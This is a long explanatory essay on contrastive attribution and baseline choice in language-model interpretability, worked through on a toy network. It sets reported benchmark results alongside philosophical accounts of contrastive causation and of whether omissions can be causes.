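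The attribution method may matter more than the foil. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) masked the tokens with the highest contrastive credit and had a second model fill the gaps to change the classifier's answer. A better attribution method should need less masking. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, with one of these second models, a fine-tuned Gemma-2b needed 33.5% of tokens masked when gradient norm chose them, 35.5% when erasure did, and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. Two more elaborate methods, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, did about as badly as random selection. On news articles with four possible labels, every method was within about three percentage points of random. All the tests used a foil, so the results rank the methods but do not show whether the foil helped.

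The most realistic test so far is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines why small Qwen3 models chose wrong tokens rather than correct ones on standard benchmarks. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did not in this model, although it did in the 4-billion-parameter model.

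Tan and colleagues also found that in 23 of 57 cases from three benchmarks, the credit given to the prompt's tokens did not help explain the model's mistake. Tracing the credit through the layers helped with some of these, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. Judging whether an attribution explains a mistake is partly subjective. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and after discussing their criteria they agreed on 88% of coding cases.

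In a separate check on 60 mistakes, masking fewer than two high-credit tokens on average was enough to change the model's output. This is good evidence that the tokens mattered to the mistakes. However, the check counted any change away from the wrong token as a success, so it did not test whether the output changed to the foil.

### Another output or another prompt

All of these studies compare two outputs on the same prompt, and the model never has to produce the foil. Activation patching can use a second prompt on which the foil is the actual output. The first comparison corresponds to what Miller calls a counterfactual question, and the second to a bi-factual question. Jacovi and colleagues note that their method covers only counterfactual questions.

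The choice of second prompt determines which contrast patching examines. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a pair of prompts about where the Colosseum is, one asking for the city and the other for the country, to find the components that select which attribute of a landmark to recall. Patching between these prompts tests roughly why the model said "Rome" rather than "Italy", whereas patching from the Louvre prompt tests why it said "Rome" rather than "Paris".

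The foil and the second prompt are separate choices, as the small network shows. B − R is 3 for the familiar name with the fact and −3 for the unknown name. The change in K accounts for 4 of this gap of 6, and the change in F accounts for 2. With the same two prompts but "tennis" as the foil, the gap is 2 and F accounts for all of it. If the researcher keeps the apology as the foil but uses the familiar name without the fact as her second prompt, B − R goes from 3 to 1, again entirely because of F. K has the same value on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, and she misses the leading cause despite having chosen the right foil.

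Some studies use both kinds of comparison. In the sentence about John and Mary, the second "John" gives the model a name to copy, but it also signals that John is the giver and should not be the answer. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) measured how much each "John" contributed to the logit of "John" against a contrasting output, and took the same kind of measurement on control prompts where no name repeats. In all five Pythia models, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second "John" contributed less than the first, and in three of them its contribution was negative.

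A paired prompt can also bring in units that were inactive on the original prompt. But suitable pairs are hard to construct for real mistakes, as Tan and colleagues point out, especially when the prompt is thousands of tokens long.

### Choosing a foil from a whole vocabulary

A researcher can try all 26 possible foils for each answer from a classifier with 27 labels, but a language model has tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig compared each of 80 target words with 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, using two methods. This produced 800 million explanations and took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors.

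They then grouped the foils with similar explanations. When the target was "he", female pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself" formed a group. For "black", one group consisted largely of colours and another of nationalities and places. A word like "relativity" in the prompt helped GPT-2 predict "black" over other colours, presumably because of black holes. Such groups suggest that a researcher could choose among a manageable number of foil types instead of individual words.

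A simpler rule is to use the output with the second-highest logit, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did with their labels. When the small network answers about the familiar name, that output is "tennis". The apology comes last, with a probability of 4%, so someone following this rule would never find the "can't answer" unit.

Tan and colleagues set a stricter condition, that substituting the foil for the wrong token had to put the model back on course. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 68% of the mistakes had no such foil. After further exclusions, they could use only 17% of the mistakes in agentic tasks, about 20% in coding and instruction-following, and 41% in mathematics. The method's successes therefore come from a selected minority of mistakes that a single token could have corrected.

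For each of 12 mistakes, they also tried three other plausible foils. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens with the most credit stayed the same. This suggests that foils that would correct the same mistake in similar ways give credit to mostly the same tokens, but it is weaker evidence about foils as different as "tennis" and an apology.

Many foils are also longer than one token. An apology is a whole sentence, and its first token might be "I", which could equally begin "I think he plays basketball". A researcher can instead add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, each given the tokens before it, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does:

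SLP(x, y) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

*DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a chosen part of a response in a similar way, then masks tokens in the prompt and divides the change in score among them. Both methods explain the score of one answer. A researcher who wanted to introduce a foil would have to score a second answer and subtract. The difference would depend partly on the lengths of the two answers, because each additional token can only lower an answer's summed score.

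Reward models, which score complete replies during training, avoid this problem because they give each reply a single number. *reward-lens* uses the preferred and the rejected reply to the same prompt as a ready-made pair for patching. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe why one reply scored higher than another. They tested each description by adding the behaviour it named to the lower-scoring reply and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In the best result after training on this kind of feedback, 48% of descriptions passed both tests, compared with 21% for an earlier contrastive method on the same reward model.

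Finally, a logit difference exists for any foil, including one that the model would never produce. The difference between "basketball" and "Tuesday" would mostly reflect whatever makes a sport a suitable answer. In the small network, even "tennis" can do no better than tie with "basketball", and only when F is removed, because T is always 1 and B is never lower. F explains why "basketball" gets a higher logit than "tennis", but no setting of the inputs would make the network reliably answer "tennis". Setting K to 0, by contrast, does produce the apology. A researcher can distinguish these cases by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the foil appears.

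## Causes as contrasts, and the baseline an activation is compared with

A foil specifies the alternative output, but a researcher who wants to know what a unit contributed must also choose an alternative value for the unit. In the small network, the "can't answer" unit D had a value of 0. Changing it to 2 turned "basketball" into an apology, but a zero ablation changed nothing because D was already 0. Several philosophers have argued that in all causation, something counts as a cause only in comparison with a particular alternative.

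### From two places to four

Philosophers usually treat causation as a relation between two things, a cause c and an effect e. Christopher Hitchcock objected that some causal claims then have no definite truth value. Suppose that Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking raises the risk of cancer compared with abstaining and lowers it compared with heavy smoking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Hitchcock concluded that moderate smoking has no causal relevance to cancer until someone supplies the alternative. On his view a causal claim has three places:

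c rather than c* causes e

Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, developed the idea within a theory that defines causes by their effect on probabilities. He wanted a single account of contrasts in causal claims and contrasts in why-questions, which philosophers had studied almost entirely separately.

Jonathan Schaffer gives the effect a contrast too, which makes four places:

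c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

In the encyclopedia's example, a painter named Pablo picks blue paint when he could have picked red or green. Choosing blue rather than red causes the canvas to be blue rather than red, but not blue rather than green, because choosing red would not have made it green.

In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer offers a rough test for claims of the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*": the claim is true if e* would have occurred had c* occurred. He applies it to a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station and "express" brings it there swiftly. Someone sets the switch to "local", and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting it to "local" rather than "broken" caused them to arrive rather than be derailed. Setting it to "local" rather than "express" caused them to arrive slowly rather than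 swiftly, but did not affect whether they arrived.

The unit D works much like the switch. On the prompt with the familiar name and the fact, D = 0 rather than 2 causes "basketball" rather than an apology. D = 0 rather than 1 does not cause this, because with D at 1 the logit for an apology is only 2, still below the logit of 3 for "basketball". No value of D causes "basketball" rather than "tennis", since D has no effect on either logit.

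A four-place relation also lets us link causes into chains, which a three-place relation does not. If one domino knocks over a second and the second knocks over a third, the fall of the second is the effect in one claim and the cause in the next. The two descriptions of that fall have to match, so if causes have contrasts, effects need them too. In the network, a familiar name rather than an unfamiliar one causes D to be 0 rather than 2, and D = 0 rather than 2 causes "basketball" rather than an apology. A researcher who set D to 1 would break this chain, because no name produces D = 1.

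Mismatched contrasts can explain why some apparent causal chains fail. Tom puts potassium salt in a fireplace, Dick throws in a match, and the resulting purple fire spreads and kills Harry. The salt caused the purple fire and the purple fire caused Harry's death, yet the salt did not cause his death. The salt caused the fire to be purple rather than some other colour, whereas Harry died because there was a fire rather than no fire. Because the effect in the first claim is not the cause in the second, the two claims don't imply that the salt caused his death. Schaffer lists transitivity, the principle that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, among five puzzles that contrasts solve.

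Another puzzle concerns emphasis. It sounds right to say that Socrates's drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death, but wrong to say that his drinking hemlock *at dusk* did. Both phrases describe one act, so a theory on which causation relates only a cause and an effect must either count that act as two events or explain the difference away. Schaffer takes the stress to indicate the contrast, which is drinking wine in the first case and drinking hemlock at dawn in the second. He also treats absences as contrasts, and uses contrasts to explain why people in different contexts disagree about what caused the same fire.

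The main argument for two places is that ordinary causal claims seem to have only two. "The short circuit caused the fire" makes sense without a contrast. But "Ann prefers chocolate" also makes sense by itself, although a preference is always for one thing over another. Defenders of two places can also deny that Jane's case is indeterminate, by asking whether she would still have developed cancer if she had not smoked moderately and accepting the answer.

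This reply works only if there is some fact about what she would have done instead. Abstaining may be the obvious alternative for a smoker, but a unit in a network often has no obvious alternative value. "If D had not been 0" covers both a D of 0.1, which leaves the answer at "basketball", and a D of 2, which changes it, because the output changes only once D passes 1.5. Whatever is true of causation in general, an experimenter has to choose a replacement value for D before the experiment can have a result.

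### When the alternative is a set

A comparison may also involve several alternatives at once. In 2005, Schaffer stated the view using sets of contrasts, C* and E*, rather than single events. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, use guinea pigs to show the problem that arises when only some of the alternatives in a set would have changed the effect. A guinea pig is black if it has one or two copies of the dominant variant of a certain gene, and white if it has none. If a black animal has two copies, having two rather than none caused it to be black, but having two rather than one did not. Saying that its genes caused its colour, without giving a contrast, is therefore confusing. The same statement is harmless for a white animal, because either of the other gene combinations would have made it black.

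Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, turns this difference into a restriction by arguing that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all members of C* are suitably related to members of E* or none are. The white guinea pig is a uniform case, but the black one is not if C* contains both of the other combinations. If E* is the network's apology, C* is uniform when it contains only values of D above 1.5, which all produce the apology, or only values below 1.5, none of which do. If C* contains both 1 and 2, on Northcott's account there is no fact about whether D's actual value caused the answer.

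Schaffer also required that each alternative effect be one that some alternative cause would have produced. Northcott rejects this requirement, using the example of a defence minister whose appointment leads to a higher budget than any rival's would have. He argues that the appointment still caused the budget to be higher, even if there is a lower figure that no rival would have chosen.

The two positions differ when a researcher tracks only the probability of "basketball". Her foils then include "tennis" as well as the apology, and no value of D yields "tennis". Northcott can accept that D = 0 rather than 2 caused "basketball" rather than something else. Under Schaffer's requirement, the researcher must first remove "tennis" from her foils. Northcott's reasoning seems right for the minister, but Schaffer's stricter rule has the practical advantage of stopping the researcher from crediting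 D with a contrast that D cannot affect.

Northcott's definition also assumes determinism. He suggests that if a rival minister might by chance have produced either a higher or a lower budget, the verdict would presumably depend on how likely each was. A researcher who draws replacement values at random is closer to this case.

### Which alternatives to allow

In a talk called *Contrastive Causation*, Julian Reiss argued that contrasts help only when people's judgement was ambiguous to begin with. In one of his examples, which comes from Fred Dretske, Leonike wants a bike or a scooter from a shop, cannot afford either, steals the bike and is arrested. People are inclined to answer both yes and no when asked whether stealing the *bike* caused her arrest. Naming the alternative resolves the conflict, because stealing the bike caused her arrest compared with buying it, but not compared with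 stealing the scooter.

In some unambiguous cases, an unsuitable contrast gives the wrong answer. Reiss ate a full English breakfast and later gave his talk, and nobody would say that the breakfast caused the talk. But if he had eaten poisoned porridge instead, he would not have given the talk, so "the breakfast rather than poisoned porridge" passes the test. Reiss calls this the problem of spurious preventers. To exclude them, a contrastive theory needs an account of which alternatives are admissible.

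The same thing can happen in a network. On the prompt with the unknown name, the retrieved fact F is 0 and the network apologises. Setting F to 1 raises the logit for "basketball" to 3, still below the 4 for an apology. Setting F to 2 raises it to 5, and the network answers "basketball". F being 0 rather than 2 therefore counts as a cause of the apology, even though F is never 2 on any prompt. With a large enough replacement value, a researcher could make almost any unit connected to the output look decisive.

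Which alternatives are admissible varies between fields. Weber and De Bal describe Schaffer's proposal for the law, where the alternative to a defendant's act is lawful conduct. If a boy drowns while a lifeguard naps, the court should ask what would have happened if the lifeguard had been paying attention, not if he had gone off to smoke a cigarette. In genetics, the natural alternatives are the gene combinations that animals can have. The nearest equivalent for a network is the set of values that a unit has on real prompts. This set excludes F = 2 but does not decide between 0 and 2 for D, because both occur.

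Reiss then argued that contrasts are redundant once the context has settled the alternatives, so a causal claim needs only a cause, an effect and a context. He also thought that even a fixed contrast may not settle whether one thing caused another. An assassin's shot and an induced labour both make something happen earlier than it otherwise would have, yet people say that the assassin caused the death but not that the doctor caused the birth.

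The last point is about how people use the word "cause", and an experimenter can set it aside by reporting the size of an effect. The claim that stating the alternative is redundant may be true of conversations between people who share a context. Two researchers who study the same network often don't share one, and one may assume a baseline of zero while the other assumes an average. They need to state the alternative because nothing else in the experiment reveals it.

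### What each baseline asks

The formula for the indirect effect can already express these contrasts. The unit's natural value, z₁, is c, and the replacement value, or baseline, z₂, is c*. If the output measure is a logit difference, the two outputs it compares are e and e*. In their survey of the field, Mueller and colleagues list the usual sources for z₂ as an input with a different answer, an average over many inputs, or a constant, typically zero. Unlike Schaffer's test, which gives a yes or no, the formula gives a number, so it can register a shift towards the foil even if the foil never becomes the output.

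The table shows how D varies across several baselines on the prompt with the familiar name and the fact. The logit for "basketball" stays at 3 for every baseline.

| Baseline for D | Value | R | B − R | Output | Probability of an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 0 | 0 | 3 | "basketball" | 4% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | "basketball" | 4% |
| Average of the familiar and unknown prompts | 1 | 2 | 1 | "basketball" | 24% |
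| Unknown prompt's value | 2 | 4 | −1 | apology | 71% |

The indirect effect of D on B − R is therefore 0, 2 or 4, depending on the baseline.

A zero baseline compares the model's behavior with what it would be if a unit's activation were zero. If the activation is already zero, there is no difference. Nearly all of a language model's features are at zero on any one prompt, so zero ablation has no effect for nearly all of them.

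One reason to use zero as the baseline is that it seems to stand for the absence of whatever the unit represents. The philosopher Paul Humphreys similarly defined the neutral level of a cause, in 1989, as the level at which the relevant property is completely absent. Northcott replies that this definition already assumes a particular contrast for the effect. D illustrates the difficulty, since it is 0 both when a familiar name inhibits it and when a prompt outside the chat format gives it no input.

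Zero is a normal value for D, but many units are rarely or never at zero. If a unit's value is always between 4 and 6, later layers have only received values in that range, and setting it to zero may disrupt computations unrelated to what the unit represents. A large effect would then not show that the unit's value on this prompt was important.

An **average baseline** removes what is specific to the prompt and keeps what is typical of the unit. It measures how much the unit's departure from its usual value contributes. That usual value depends on which prompts are averaged. With equal numbers of familiar and unknown names, the average D is 1. If nine out of ten names are familiar, it is 0.2, and B − R falls only from 3 to 2.6. If more than three-quarters are unknown, the average exceeds 1.5 and the network apologises. So two researchers could disagree about D just because one had collected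 more prompts about famous people.

An average can also be a value that the unit never takes. D is always 0 or 2, since chat format and familiarity are each either present or absent. No prompt produces a D of 1, which would push against answering half as strongly as a D of 2.

A **resampled** baseline avoids such in-between values. The researcher replaces the unit's value with the one it has on another prompt, chosen at random, and repeats this many times. This tests what difference it makes that the unit had its value for this prompt rather than for some other prompt in the collection. If half the prompts in the collection are familiar and half unknown, B − R is 3 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half. The mean is 1, as with the average baseline, but the network now apologises in half of the runs instead of never.

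The mean effect does not show this split. By Northcott's standard, the set of replacements is not uniform, and a single verdict about D would be misleading. Reporting how often each output occurred would be more informative than the mean alone.

Using a unit's value from a **paired prompt** as the baseline gives the narrowest contrast, since it tests only how far the unit accounts for the difference between the two prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the second prompt largely defines the task. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, for example, replacing one name with a random name changes the task to choosing the right person over a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

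When patched values come from real prompts, each component takes only values that it could have had anyway, and researchers have argued for using such values for this reason. The combination of values may still be new. In the small network, a familiar name keeps D at 0, so a familiar name and a D of 2 never occur together normally. Patching D alone creates that combination. This is useful because it shows what D does when nothing else changes, but a real network might respond to such a conflict in ways that it never does in normal use.

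A fifth option is a constant learned by trial and error to harm the network's performance as little as possible. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed this method and call it optimal ablation. For D, the constant that works best across the familiar and unknown prompts together is about 1.2, which leaves B − R at 0.6. Like the average, this constant is a value that D never takes. Optimal ablation measures how much worse the network performs when D is fixed at the best constant instead of varying between prompts.

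### Gradients and the path from a baseline

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in the actual input, so it implicitly compares that input with a value very close to it, even though no baseline is specified. This is why gradient × input assigned no credit to K for preventing the apology on the familiar prompt, where the gradient through D is zero.

In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which brings back an explicit baseline. The method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the result by the distance travelled. For K and the apology logit R, with K′ as the baseline, the credit is

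IG = (K − K′) × ∫₀¹ (∂R/∂K) dα

where the derivative is taken at K′ + α(K − K′).

H and F stay at 1 while K rises from its baseline of 0 to 1. Until K reaches 2/3, D is 2 − 3K and R is twice that, so the gradient of R with respect to K is −6. After that, D and the gradient are both 0. The gradient averages −6 × 2/3 = −4 over the whole path, so K receives a credit of −4 for R. This equals the whole change in R, from 4 with an unfamiliar name to 0 with a familiar one. The ordinary gradient gave K no credit because it measures only the slope at the end of the path, where R no longer changes with K.

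The result again depends on c*. Suppose the baseline sets all three inputs to 0. H and K then rise together, the input to D is 2α − 3α = −α, and D stays at 0 throughout. Neither input gets any credit for R. That is correct for this comparison, since the network produces no apology for an unknown name outside the chat format. But a researcher who wanted to know why a familiar name gets no apology *in a chat* would need a different baseline, because this comparison doesn't address her question.

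If she instead uses the average of the familiar and unknown prompts as her baseline, K starts at 0.5, where R is 1, so K's credit is only −1. The two values of D averaged 1, but averaging the inputs first gives a D of 0.5 because the function bends. So "the average baseline" is ambiguous unless one says what was averaged.

Integrated gradients also passes through states that the network never enters, such as a name that is 30% familiar. Researchers approximate the integral with a few steps, and Mueller and colleagues used five in their benchmark. For the small network, averaging the gradient at K = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives −3.6 rather than the exact −4.

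### How much the choice changes in experiments

The baseline can change which mechanism a researcher finds as well as the size of its effect. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The *MIB* benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

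where m is a logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full network's logit difference, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything.

In the small network, one can treat F and D as the two components, use B − R as the measure, and test each component alone as a circuit on the familiar prompt.

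| Circuit | Zero baseline | Average baseline | Unknown prompt's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D alone | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With a zero baseline, F appears to be the whole mechanism, because D is at zero whether or not the circuit includes it. With either of the other baselines, D accounts for twice as much as F. The network, prompt and foil are the same in every column.

Mueller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in real models. They used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing the value each connection carries, and ranked the connections by this estimate. They built circuits of ten sizes from the highest-ranked connections, ranging from 0.1% of the network to all of it. They then calculated how far faithfulness fell from 1 across the sizes, so lower scores are better. The table gives the three cases in which they tried all three kinds of baseline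 for the ranking.

| Task and model | Random ranking | Average | Learned constant | Paired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Choosing the right name, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

On GPT-2 Small, the circuits found with paired prompts were far closer to the full model than the other circuits were. Across the eleven combinations of task and model, paired prompts did better than averages in ten and equally well in one. The mean score was 0.08 for paired prompts and 0.19 for averages.

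This does not establish that paired prompts find the true mechanism. Mueller and colleagues tested each circuit by replacing everything outside it with values from paired prompts, whatever baseline they had used to find it. Circuits found with paired prompts were therefore tested with the same kind of baseline used to find them, and the researchers say they expected those circuits to do better for this reason.

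They also ran one test without this bias, on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether the circuit's connections ranked above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average baseline scored 0.78, the learned constant 0.77 and the paired prompt 0.73, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. The paired prompt, which had a large lead on GPT-2 Small, came last of the three here, but the differences were small and came from a single artificial model.

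The results suggest that all three baselines detect real effects, and that much of the apparent advantage of paired prompts comes from using the same baseline in the test as in the search. Mueller and colleagues did not include zero ablation in the comparison, so their results don't show how often the problem with silent units arises in practice.

Integrated gradients sometimes changed the scores substantially. Using a path between the two prompts' inputs improved Qwen-2.5's score on names from 0.16 to 0.03 but worsened its score on multiple choice from 0.08 to 0.14. A version that varied the activations directly scored 0.01 and 0.04 on the same two tasks. But on the harder set of science questions, that version scored 0.37 for Llama-3.1, worse than the plain method's 0.18.

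Another part of the benchmark comes closer to Schaffer's test, because it predicts which output should replace the actual one. A person adding 17 and 25 carries a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, some part of it should represent whether to carry. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying, so if a researcher copies that part's value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In the four-place form, carrying rather than not carrying causes the answer to be 42 rather than 32.

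The researchers trained a method to find the directions in the model's activations that best fitted such predictions. For the carried 1 in Llama-3.1, the predicted answer appeared in 52% of cases on average across layers and in 66% at the best layer. In Gemma-2, the figures were 31% and 37%. The same method did much better at locating the answer a model was about to give to a multiple-choice question, averaging 95% in Gemma-2 and 90% in Llama-3.1.

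A logit difference might have counted some of the failures as partial successes, because the patch could have moved the model towards 32 without making it output 32. The models may also handle carrying in a way that patching a single part does not capture. Either way, the stricter test shows how far a claim of the form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*" holds when the experimenter fixes all four terms in advance.

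## Whether an omission can be a cause

On the prompt with the familiar name, the small network answers "basketball" rather than apologising partly because the "can't answer" unit D is at 0 rather than 2. That claim states its contrasts, but many philosophers would still reject it because it gives causal credit to a unit that stayed inactive. Their standard example is a gardener who fails to water the plants, which then die. Most people would say that his failure caused their death. The argument against saying so is short:

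1. Causes and effects are events.
2. The gardener's not watering the plants is not an event.
3. Therefore it caused nothing.

Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem*, call this the relational difficulty, since a relation seems to need two things to relate. They separate it from the potency difficulty, which is that nothing passes from an absence to its supposed effect, just as no energy or momentum travelled from the gardener to the leaves. An answer to one difficulty may not resolve the other. Hugh Mellor, for example, held that causes are facts, and it is a fact that nobody watered the plants. This removes the first premise, but it is still hard to see how a physical process could start from such a fact.

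The conclusion is also hard to accept because ordinary causal processes can include absences as intermediate steps. Beheading, for example, kills by cutting off the brain's supply of oxygenated blood. If a lack of oxygen causes nothing, then beheading someone does not cause their death, at least not in the way everyone supposes.

### Explaining without causing

Helen Beebee accepts the argument and concludes that common sense is mistaken about absences. As Botterill and Lavelle report, she thinks of an event's causal history as a network made up only of events. If Jones fails to close a fire door and a fire results, the fire's causal history does not include his failure. The failure can still explain the fire, because an explanation may describe how the history would have gone if something else had happened. Beebee treats death in a vacuum the same way. If someone throws Flora into a void,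 the void does not cause her death. A speaker who mentions the void is telling the listener that the events that would have kept her alive did not occur.

Beebee's view has some independent support, since explanations often cite things that are not events. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is a good explanation, although there was no event of somebody-or-other shooting him, only one particular shooting. Botterill and Lavelle reply that these are meant to be causal explanations, and that Beebee has to say how an absence can causally explain something without being a cause. They consider whether she could answer that absences are background conditions, like the dry undergrowth that lets a cigarette start a forest fire. But this answer depends on a narrow sense of "cause". Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, uses a more inclusive sense, in which the oxygen and the dry wood are causes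 of a forest fire just as the lightning is. In that sense, an absence that is a background condition is also a cause.

Phil Dowe relies on the potency difficulty instead. In his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum, and a causal interaction is a meeting of such paths in which they exchange some of that quantity. A thrown rock carries momentum to a window. If nobody throws a rock, nothing links the non-throwing to the intact window. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, calls the relation in cases like this quasi-causation and defines it by what would have happened. The failure of A to occur quasi-caused B if B occurred, A did not, and something else, x, occurred such that:

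- x caused B, and
- if A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with x.

In the gardener example, x is the drying out of the plants, which killed them and which watering would have stopped. Dowe's definition of prevention has the same form. A prevented B if A interacted with a process due to some x, and x would have caused B if A had not occurred.

The small network contains a clear case of prevention in this sense. The chat format (H) would have caused an apology, but the familiar name (K) prevented it by outweighing H's contribution at D. The inactivity of D fits the definition of an omission less easily. The retrieved fact (F) caused the answer "basketball", and D would have prevented that answer if its value had been 2. But D has no connection to F or to the logit for "basketball" (B). D would have prevented the answer by raising the apology logit (R), and the only link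 between R and B is the network's comparison of its logits. The inactivity of D fits the definition if that comparison counts as an interaction.

Dowe also explains that people don't notice the difference between causation and quasi-causation partly because they often can't tell which they are looking at. Holding someone's head under water kills by preventing the person from getting oxygen, though it seems a clear case of causing a death. Smoking may damage the heart by stopping some process that normally keeps diseased cells in check. The two relations also serve the same practical purposes, since a person can use an omission to bring something about or cite it as evidence.

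Dowe argues that intuitions about single cases can't settle whether an omission can be a cause, because they differ between cases that every theory treats alike. People readily say that someone caused a drowning by failing to prevent it, but few would say that a person caused the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark. A theory that admits negative causes counts both as causation, and one that excludes them counts neither.

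The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the legal philosopher Michael Moore with Beebee among those who deny that absences are causes. In his 2009 book *Causation and Responsibility*, Moore held that an omission is nothing at all and so causes nothing. On his view, people who deserve blame for an omission deserve it because the harm depended on what they failed to do. For example, if a swimmer drowns while a lifeguard naps, the lifeguard is to blame because the death depended on the lifeguard's failure to help.

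### Keeping omissions as causes

David Lewis did not count absences as causes in his early work, but he later changed his mind. He agreed that an absence is not a thing but rejected the first premise, that causation always relates two things. Under the counterfactual test that Collins, Hall and Paul give in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, the failure of an event of type C to occur caused an event e if e would not have occurred had an event of type C occurred. Hall points out that this conditional is about an ordinary event, such as a watering, and what would have followed from it. Asserting it doesn't require believing in a special kind of negative event. The test resolves the relational difficulty, but it counts far more absences as causes than anyone would normally mention.

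Jonathan Schaffer replies to the potency difficulty that many undisputed causes also have no physical connection to their effects. In many guns, the trigger only moves a catch that was holding back a compressed spring, and the spring drives the firing pin. Similarly, a nerve signal makes a muscle contract by releasing calcium, which shifts a protein that was blocking the muscle's filaments from attaching to each other. Schaffer calls this causation by disconnection, and it is hard to say what would count as causation if pulling a trigger and moving one's arm do not.

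Dowe can reply that these are also cases of quasi-causation that people mistake for causation. This reply is consistent, and he accepts that the mistake is common. But it makes genuine causation much rarer than it seemed, and his theory then explains little about most of what biologists and engineers call causes. Collins and colleagues make a related objection to all theories based on physical connection. If Suzy kisses Billy and he blushes, tracing the energy transferred between them does not tell us much about why he blushed.

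Schaffer also uses his four-place relation to supply the event that the second premise says is missing. He takes phrases like "the gardener's not watering" to refer to what the gardener actually did, such as napping, with the negative wording supplying the contrast. The gardener's napping rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than blossom, but his napping rather than watching the news did not. As for potency, Schaffer says that even if no connection runs from the nap to the wilting, one would have run from the watering to the blossoming.

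Botterill and Lavelle find fault with both parts. The gardener might have died before the plants did, in which case he was not napping or doing anything else. Their main objection is that Schaffer puts the causal process in the wrong place. They use the case of Albert Alexander, an Oxfordshire policeman with a severe bacterial infection. Doctors gave him 160 mg of penicillin on 12 February 1941 and he began to recover, but the laboratory could not make enough for another large dose, and he died on 15 March. The lack of penicillin caused his death. But to interfere with the process that was killing him, someone would have had to act on the bacteria multiplying in his body. Botterill and Lavelle conclude that the causal process took place there, not in an imaginary course of treatment.

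Botterill and Lavelle themselves hold that talk of absences refers loosely to actual situations. "The lack of penicillin caused his death" means that there was a situation marked by the lack of penicillin, that this situation caused his death, and that in the circumstances his death depended on the lack, which would have done no harm without the infection. On this view the everyday claim is true, but only things that exist are causes. However, "the situation" is vague, and the speaker may know almost nothing about it except what was missing. Botterill and Lavelle accept this because people usually don't know the details of causal processes.

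Both criticisms of Schaffer are weaker when applied to the small network. A unit always has some value, so "D's not being active" always refers to an actual state. The test of where one could interfere also gives a different result. Setting F to 0 stops the network from answering "basketball" by disrupting the process that produced the answer. Setting D to 2 also stops it, but leaves that process untouched. B stays at 3, and another answer scores higher. When outputs compete, one can therefore interfere with an outcome along an unused path as well as along the path that led to it.

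### Production and dependence

Most of the examples that favour negative causes are cases of double prevention, in which one event stops a second that would have stopped a third, so the third occurs. Hall describes a wartime mission in which Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs her target. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, but the fight took place hundreds of miles away and Suzy never knew about it. Hall found that people's intuitions about whether Billy's shot caused the bombing varied a good deal, so he turned to three general principles that conflict with the claim that it did.

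One principle of causation is that a continuous series of intermediate causes connects a cause to its effect. No such series links Billy's shot at Enemy to Suzy's bombing. Some philosophers fill the gap with omissions, such as Enemy's failure to approach Suzy and Enemy's failure to fire. Hall replies that even if these omissions have locations, they need not lie on Suzy's path. She might have swerved if Enemy had attacked, in which case the attack would have happened somewhere she never actually flew.

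Hall's second principle is that whether one event causes another depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what happens elsewhere. Suppose that Enemy was waiting for radio instructions when Billy shot him, and that his base would have told him to attack the nearest target. Now suppose the base would have ordered him home. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight are the same in both versions, but the bombing depends on the shot only in the first. So if dependence is enough for causation, whether Billy caused the bombing depends on what the base would have ordered.

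The third is transitivity. Enemy's alarm clock woke him that morning, and without it he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot. If the alarm caused the shot and the shot caused the bombing, then by transitivity the alarm caused the bombing. This is absurd, because the alarm only helped create a threat that Billy then removed.

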